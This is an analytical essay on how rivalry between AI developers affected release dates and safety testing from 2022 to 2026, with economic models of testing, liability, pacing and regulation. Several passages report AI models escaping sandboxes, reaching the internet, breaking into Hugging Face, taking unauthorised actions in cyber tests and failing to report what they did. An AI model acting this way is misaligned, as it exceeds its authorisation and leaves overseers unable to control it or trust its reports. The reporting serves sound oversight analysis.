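In mid-November 2022, OpenAI staff were preparing to release their next model, GPT-4, early the following year. Executives told them to put out a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks, The New York Times reported in February 2023. Some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also expected public feedback to help improve GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

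This is one of the few cases in which a published account describes the plan before and after it changed and gives rivals as part of the reason. OpenAI would have hoped for feedback even without a rival, since feedback is the free testing that August and Niculescu describe. It rushed out the weaker model but did not rush GPT-4, which it kept testing after training finished in August 2022 and released in March 2023.

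Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and did not sell it. In its March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. ChatGPT's release therefore helped end the delay by removing a reason for it. Anthropic may also have wanted some of the customers OpenAI was winning, but the essay does not give that as the reason.

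Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented Bing Chat the next day. The New York Times later published parts of an internal email in which a Microsoft executive argued that the first company to launch a new kind of product wins in the long run just because it started first. Research on pioneering brands only weakly supports this claim. He also called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later, which matches the reasoning of Roy and Bagchi's patching model. Within days of the launch, Bing Chat had insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

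Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tried Bard before its release had asked the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her own team. Bloomberg's sources said that Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. The company had already made a costly public mistake with Bard, when a factual error in its first advertisement for the product helped to wipe about $100 billion off its parent company's market value in a day.

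### From months of testing to days

Testers had about six months to evaluate GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had pressed its safety staff to finish testing the model for catastrophic risks in about a week. The newspaper's sources blamed the rush on a launch date that the company's leaders had set. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

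A wrongful-death lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025 alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024 because Google was going to present its own new models on 14 May. So far this is only one side's claim, but if OpenAI's calendars and messages confirm it, GPT-4o would be as clear a case of preemption as ChatGPT.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure from companies including Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

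That reply could be correct. On the basic fault-detection curve, testers who work 26 times as fast find as much in one week as they previously did in 26 (own calculation). Automation may provide that speed for questions testers have already written down, but it helps less with problems nobody has thought of. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into testing. At the old speed, a problem that takes two months to find on average has about an 11 per cent chance of being found in one week (own calculation).

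The periods also cover different things. The six months for GPT-4 cover its whole evaluation, the week for GPT-4o covers one set of tests, and the days for o3 are the time particular testers had. A developer that releases models more often may change less each time, as Mozilla did with Firefox. The trend is worrying, but it does not show how much less OpenAI knew about o3 at release than about GPT-4.

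Google took a different kind of shortcut with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, which describes a model's tests and risks, until about three weeks later. Google said that the early version was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. The delay limited what outsiders could check in those weeks, but it doesn't show that Google tested less.

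In December 2025, Altman told employees that improving ChatGPT was a "code red". Axios' *AI+* (2025) listed three sources of pressure on him: Wall Street, chatbot users and Google, whose Gemini 3 had come out two weeks earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, overruling employees who had asked for more time to improve it, according to The Wall Street Journal. Their complaint was about the model's quality, not skipped safety tests. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the code red was not why the model came out that week. The code red also postponed other OpenAI products, including advertising and a shopping assistant.

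### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Some developers have written their response to rivals into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. The April 2025 version says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

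The third condition becomes easier to meet once a dangerous model is freely available without safeguards, because another one then adds little to the total risk. A single careless developer could therefore allow OpenAI, and anyone else with the same clause, to loosen their requirements, even if every other developer would have preferred to keep theirs. Such a release may come soon, because Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot prevent users from removing its safeguards.

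Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar passage. Under the October 2024 version, if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but would also acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, of February 2026, went further. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

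OpenAI's clause takes effect after a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's condition can apply before anyone has, because it depends only on how close the race is. The race has been close for the past two years, with a median stay of about seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, so a "significant" lead would be rare. The condition matches Armstrong and colleagues' account of how much caution a leader can take without losing the race. It describes a developer's incentives accurately, but it is weakest as a safeguard when the race is close.

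In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company explained that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the concerns it addressed were still theoretical.

### Limited releases in early 2026

By the spring of 2026, developers were also holding back models that were ready to use. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported that the model could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's last public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown ones in open-source software. OpenAI was finishing a similar model and planned to release it to only a small group of companies.

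Anthropic and its rival both chose to restrict access, although a rival so close behind should have made Anthropic hurry if it was racing to be first with the general public. A patch could not have undone the likely damage from a wide release. A limited release also costs less than a full delay, because the developer can still charge selected customers.

Governments also changed release dates. In June, Altman told staff that OpenAI would give GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati linked this to the US government's wish to review new models before public release. An outsider who saw only the restricted launch might have attributed it to caution at OpenAI.

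OpenAI also withdrew a model from internal use after it got round its restrictions and posted test results on the open internet. The company restored the model after improving the safeguards, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. One employee wrote that the withdrawal had come at the expense of "internal acceleration", meaning the speed of OpenAI's own research. No law required OpenAI to do this. But it disclosed the episode at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's work in mathematics, so its rivals could not have responded to its restraint at the time.

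### The pauses of August and September

In August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the background to these decisions. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work.

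The safeguards also required more computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the increase from the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. On the same chips, ten weeks of work would then take twelve (own calculation). Unlike a two-week pause, this slows OpenAI down for as long as the monitoring runs.

A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But at the end of August, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to two incidents that the company had reported in late July. Anthropic told Axios that it had needed time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes,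 the closed systems in which it tests models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar reasons to worry. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by their models during cyber tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's statement that no pause was required is therefore weak evidence of how safe its models were compared with OpenAI's.

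By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that with suitable tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers and warned other users that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. That week, Anthropic released new versions of its models that were less likely to set off safeguards. It promised 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

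Both companies were then preparing to go public, and each was the other's main rival. If competition alone set the level of safeguards, both companies should have changed theirs in the same direction. The comparison is rough, though, because Anthropic may have made its filters more accurate without weakening them.

Later in September, OpenAI's latest model got past the company's new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September, it said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models'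 internet access.

That September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Companies kept launching new models despite this. In September, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models, according to the newspaper Nikkei, and the large US developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12, according to NDTV. That is nearly one launch a day from about 15 companies (own calculation). NDTV sees no sign of a slowdown in these figures. But its US count includes variants and smaller versions, and it gives no figure for earlier months. The models launched in September had also mostly finished training before the pauses began, so a slowdown in training would show up in launches only later.

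### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented account of time pressure in 2026 is a New York Times article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, dated 29 September (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). DT Next also ran the full article, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

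Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The reporters saw the messages, which are stronger evidence than a recollection.

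It is good evidence of schedule pressure but does not show who or what set the schedule. In the article, the executives mention release dates but no rivals. Only Joshua Saxe, an executive at a security company, mentions competitors. He said that OpenAI seemed to have focused more on beating them than on securing its systems. The emails do not fully support Marcus' subtitle, "They raced ahead, anyway".

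A longer test would not have helped by itself either. The models did the damage during testing, so testing for another month without monitoring would have prolonged the exposure. OpenAI saved the time and effort of supervising the tests. Like Boeing after its 2012 simulator session, the company had a warning and did not act on it.

A company-specific explanation is also possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety work, partly blamed very bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI, though he added that other AI companies were not much better. OpenAI at first disregarded some outside researchers who reported flaws in its ordinary systems, where no model was waiting for release. This looks more like a general weakness in its security than the effect of a launch date. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took all such reports seriously and was changing its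 security practices, but recognised that it needed to move faster.

### The return of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the original GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at a lower price. The new Astra scored 62 on that index, ahead of Carbon's 60 but behind Fable 5.2's 65.

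OpenAI also lowered its standard price per unit of text by 20 per cent. A late seller can win back customers by lowering its price, as Ruggeri and Soyer suggested for the release games. But OpenAI could have cut the price just because the new model was cheaper to use. The cost of a typical task on the index fell from $6.24 to $4.00, or 36 per cent (own calculation).

Bloomberg points out that OpenAI's release came days before Anthropic's shares began trading, but the timing does not show that OpenAI chose the date for that reason. OpenAI had put off its own share sale until the next year, which should have eased the pressure to impress investors immediately.

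OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, despite rating both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Astra was also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. This could be a policy working as intended, or the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe, in which better safeguards lead to bolder releases. To tell which, one would need to know how much risk remained after the safeguards.

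At the end of November, OpenAI said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company complained of making such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI did not quantify the cost. It made the claim in an essay arguing for standards that would apply to every developer, and that argument is stronger if developers lose ground by acting alone. OpenAI's lower place on the index is consistent with a real loss, but GPT-6.1 might not have led the index either.

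InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed a new model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks, and that the company described the decision as unrelated to any security incident.

### What staff say about the pressure

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

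An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were being tested, which supports Anthropic's last point.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the employees in the report are unnamed and that executives did not answer the specific charge about profits. That charge is also broader than competition, since a company with no rivals could put profits first too.

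The Brazilian business magazine *Exame* notes in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt during the debate, and that OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation the day before the Axios report. Anthropic had meanwhile suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access.

Other accounts do blame competition. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly in what the article calls an "all-out pursuit" of dangerous technology. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how OpenAI researchers set an internal model to work on a famous mathematical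 problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. In that case the companies were competing over research results, and no customer was waiting for a release.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. According to a Reuters analysis relayed by Reporter.gr, distrust between Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes an agreement harder, and the companies are also racing for computing power and a stock market listing. Investors' expectations raise the cost of delay, but they are only partly due to rivalry, since OpenAI would need to pay for its chips even if Anthropic did not exist.

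### The main cases

| Date | What the developer did | Who reports it | Is a rival the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT at about two weeks' notice | The New York Times | Yes, along with user feedback |
| 2022–23 | Anthropic held back Claude for about a year | Anthropic | No; it did not want to speed up AI progress |
| Feb–Mar 2023 | Microsoft put speed first with Bing Chat; Google launched Bard over staff objections | The New York Times, Bloomberg | Yes |
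| May 2024 | OpenAI fitted risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week | The Washington Post | Only in a lawsuit |
| Mar–Apr 2025 | Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card three weeks after release | Google | No |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI gave some o3 testers less than a week | Financial Times | Yes, according to unnamed sources |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 although some staff wanted more time | The Wall Street Journal | Disputed |
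| Spring 2026 | Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | Axios | No |
| Months before July 2026 | OpenAI executives pressed for quick tests and added no monitoring | DT Next | Only by an outside expert |
| June 2026 | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 | Schwartz and colleagues | No; the government wanted to review models |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI slowed Astra and paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI | No |
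| Summer 2026 | Anthropic paused some training for several weeks | Nolan | No |
| Sep 2026 | Meta said it had delayed a Muse model | Meta's chief executive | No |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Bloomberg | No |
| 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks | InfoCom | No |

### Which explanations fit

Preemption best explains the launches of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI changed its plan partly because it feared a rival's chatbot, and a Microsoft executive believed that a lead of weeks could decide the market. Google was already behind ChatGPT when it rushed Bard, so its motive was closer to the cost of delay, because every month without a chatbot gave OpenAI more time to win users. GPT-5.2 is a weaker example of the same motive, because OpenAI denies that the code red set the release date.

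The pauses of 2026 are consistent with developers trying to avoid their own losses from failure. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its authorisation, a fault that paying customers would notice and resent. Even a seller without rivals would have reason to fix it before release. The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere hurt outsiders, but they also harmed the developers through bad publicity, investigations and alarm among their own staff.

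In the running example, a cost of delay of 4 moves the best release date from 65.5 to 38.7. If the cost of a field fault rises from 30 to 130, the best date returns to 65.5 (own calculation). Strong competition can therefore coexist with long testing if failures cost the seller enough. Nothing suggests that the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic eased in 2026. The change was in the evidence that their models could cause serious damage before release.

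The pauses also fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back when they think the shared danger is high. But a developer would pause after an incident whether it feared a common disaster or its own losses, and public statements do not show which fear led to the pauses. The pauses fit Gan's model less well, because no lab in that model gains by waiting alone. However, a lab in it also loses almost nothing by a short wait, so a pause of a few weeks is only weak evidence against the model.

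Some sceptics quoted by Hindustan Times think the companies delayed their share sales for financial reasons and used safety as a convenient excuse. This might explain a delayed share sale, but it is harder to see why a company would halt training and cancel a product to support that excuse.

It is still unclear how much competition affected the releases of GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To find out, an investigator would need the original test plans and a count of the new problems testers were still finding when each model came out.

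The available evidence is also skewed toward rushed tests and publicized pauses. Employees who think a test was rushed have a reason to talk to journalists, and companies that pause have a reason to announce it. Routine releases with adequate tests do not get this attention. Most of the staff accounts concern OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although the ten Chinese companies in Nikkei's count launched 16 models in a single month.

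## Measures that make longer testing pay

The release date that suits a seller can be too early for everyone else. When customers leave during a delay, many of them buy from a rival. The seller loses those sales, but the rival gains them and the customers still have a program. This part of the cost of delay, called business stealing, is not a loss to society as a whole. The seller also does not account for external harm, which is damage from faults that other people pay for.

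Let d_s be what society loses from one more unit of delay, with business stealing taken out, and let h be the external harm from each field fault. The seller's formula for the number of faults left, (c1 + d)/[b(c3 − c2)], then becomes:

society's best number of faults left = (c1 + d_s)/[b(c3 − c2 + h)]

Suppose the seller in the running example has a cost of delay of 9, of which 7.2 is sales that would go to a rival, so d_s is 1.8. Suppose also that each field fault does 75 of damage to outsiders. The seller releases at time 27.2 with 6.67 faults, while the best release time for society is 71.5, with 0.47 faults. Including the damage to outsiders, the early release costs society about 913 and the later one about 417 (own calculations).

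The seller can also release too late, because d_s includes what users lose by waiting. If faults hurt no outsiders and users gain an extra 10 per unit of time, d_s is 11.8. The best release date for society is then about time 23, with 8.5 faults, which is earlier than the seller's date. With external harm at 75, however, the seller's date would be too late only if d_s exceeded 39 (own calculations).

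The table shows how five kinds of measure would change the seller's choice when d_s is 1.8 and h is 75 (own calculations).

| Measure | Change in the example | Release time | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.2 | 6.67 |
| Liability for a third of the external harm | A field fault costs the seller 55 instead of 30 | 38.7 | 3.33 |
| Liability for all of the external harm | A field fault costs the seller 105 | 50.3 | 1.67 |
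| Required test period | No sales before time 71.5 | 71.5 | 0.67 |
| Published test results | Each fault at release also loses 15 in sales | 35.0 | 4.17 |
| Staged access | Selected customers bring in half of what delay would lose | 37.1 | 3.67 |
| Agreed pacing | Rivals wait too, so delay costs 1.8 | 48.4 | 1.87 |
| Full liability and agreed pacing | Both changes | 71.5 | 0.47 |

The seller tests for as long as society would choose only if full liability is combined with agreed pacing. Under full liability alone, it still rushes to avoid losing customers to its rival. It still ignores harm to outsiders if pacing is agreed without liability.

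### Liability for harm

A court could in principle correct both errors with damages alone, but it would have to charge 332 per fault, more than four times the harm (own calculation). Ordinary compensation corrects them only partly, and even less if victims cannot show which product hurt them. It also fails for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

Liability has the advantage that it can apply to damage done before release. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over such damage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. These are allegations, and it is too early to say whether the case will make developers test for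 longer.

### Required tests and audits

A required test period removes the cost of delay from the seller's decision about how long to test. If the seller cannot sell before time 71.5, it gains no customers by stopping its testers at 27.2. It keeps them working until 65.5, the least-cost date, and then waits to release. The software then has 0.67 faults left, close to the social optimum, even though the seller pays nothing for external harm.

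The right period is hard to choose. A program that starts with 68 faults should go on sale at about 83, and one that starts with 17 at about 60 (own calculations), so any single period would be too short for the first or too long for the second. A regulator could require a result instead of a length of testing. But nobody can count the faults in an AI model, so the rule would have to name particular tests, and developers could prepare their models for those tests and neglect other dangers.

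An audit checks whether the seller ran the tests it claims to have run. This helps most when staff have concealed shortcuts from their managers, or managers have concealed them from the public. A bad result delays the release only if someone can refuse permission for it. The auditor also has to be independent, and a lack of independence was a weakness in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Published test results

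Publishing test results makes faults more expensive for the seller if customers read the results and buy less of a faulty product. Customers have good reason to do this when the faults hurt them. A company choosing a chatbot wants accurate answers, but it has much less reason to pay extra for safeguards against an attack on a stranger's computers. Published results therefore do little to reduce harm to third parties unless a court or regulator uses them.

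These measures also do little if priority matters more than quality. Protein structures were rushed even though their quality scores were public. A company may also publish only part of what an evaluator finds. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that full details would help other developers go faster.

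That is a real drawback of disclosure, although the argument is also convenient for companies with commercial secrets. Publishing safety test results without the methods behind the speed-up would avoid most of the problem.

### Staged access

A seller that releases to selected customers first earns some revenue while it continues testing, which halves the cost of delaying the general release in the table. The calculation assumes that these customers meet few faults, which is reasonable for a small group that uses the product carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to models in 2026, so the approach is practical for AI.

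Selling to selected customers before general release works only if they pay enough to matter and are unlikely to misuse the product. It can backfire, because a seller that is not yet willing to release to everyone may start selling to a few customers earlier than it would otherwise have sold to anyone. It also does not prevent damage during internal use.

### Agreed pacing

If rivals agree to delay their releases together, few customers can switch from one to another, so each firm loses less by waiting. But each would still gain by breaking the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep holding back together only if they see each other's progress soon enough to respond.

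In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a plan to address competitive pressure. First, every frontier developer would have evaluators inside the company so that others can verify what it does. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

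In July 2026, two months before his essay, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of pacing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

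John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The statement did not change the rewards for racing, but it may have changed what the companies expect of one another. That could matter even without a binding agreement if the companies are in the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where expectations decide whether firms race.

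### What developers have promised

Anthropic began the first step of Amodei's plan in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the strength of the new arrangement, because bank supervisors work for public authorities with legal powers. He wants AI evaluators to verify a company's safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. He does not list approving releases among their tasks.

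Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than he promised. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A team from Apollo will spend four months at the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

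Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

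The terms protect the assessors in some ways. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is a more serious gap for release decisions, because an assessor who does not compare the test plan with the tests that were run cannot tell whether managers shortened them to meet a date. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, should come closer, since it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

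METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of individual models. METR designed the assessment to be repeated regularly, independent of public releases. This is a sensible way to study risks from internal use, but developers can release models between assessments, so the schedule gives them no reason to delay a release.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), only 308 words long. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper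 that it was "no substitute for hard law".

The companies have since accepted some deadlines for setting up oversight, but these do not specify how long a model must be tested. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed on 3 December to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee should meet to review compliance.

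Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair when companies hire the people who judge them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, and that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such ties don't show that an evaluator's findings are wrong, but they are a reason to publish the evidence behind those findings where possible and to use several evaluators with different sources of money.

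### What the laws require

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

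The report slightly constrains the release date, because the developer cannot lawfully deploy the model until the report is ready. If the law covered the model, this would rule out a gap like the three weeks between Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its model card. But a developer could still test for only a few days and publish a report describing those tests.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than one day's sales. If a week's delay lost the company a fifth of that week's revenue, it would lose about $1.9 million (own calculations), so the first-violation fine alone would not make it wait. A public finding that it broke the law might cost it more than the fine.

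California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers. Illinois' SB 315 has similar rules from the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits, which will be annual from 2028. The prospect of an annual audit may discourage developers from skipping promised tests, but the audit can come months after a release, too late to prevent a test from being skipped.

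The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A 3 per cent fine equals about 11 days' revenue (own calculation), but losing access to the European market could cost far more.

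Even so, the Act does not require the Commission's approval before each release. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* mentions complaints that the law delays Europeans' access to the newest models. If the complaints are right, the law already affects release dates in Europe, though developers may also delay launches there for other reasons.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the release date |
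|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary; access has begun at Anthropic and OpenAI has signed agreements | Provides information only |
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement | Published in July 2026 | None; it asks for means of pacing |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines at the end of December | Provides information, unless a company lets its board or auditor stop a release |
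| California's SB 53 | In force | Provides information only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No deployment without a report, but no minimum period of testing |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; annual audits from 2028 | Audits may discourage skipped tests |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce duties on general-purpose models | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

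### Competition law

An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output. If that is its only purpose, the court is unlikely to accept safety as a justification. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court weighs its benefits against its harm to competition.

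The law has good reason to treat agreements between sellers with suspicion. In the earlier case where faults hurt no outsiders and users gain an extra 10 per unit of time, the best release time for society is 23, but an agreement would move the release from 27 to 48. Sellers who discuss release dates might also find it easy to discuss prices.

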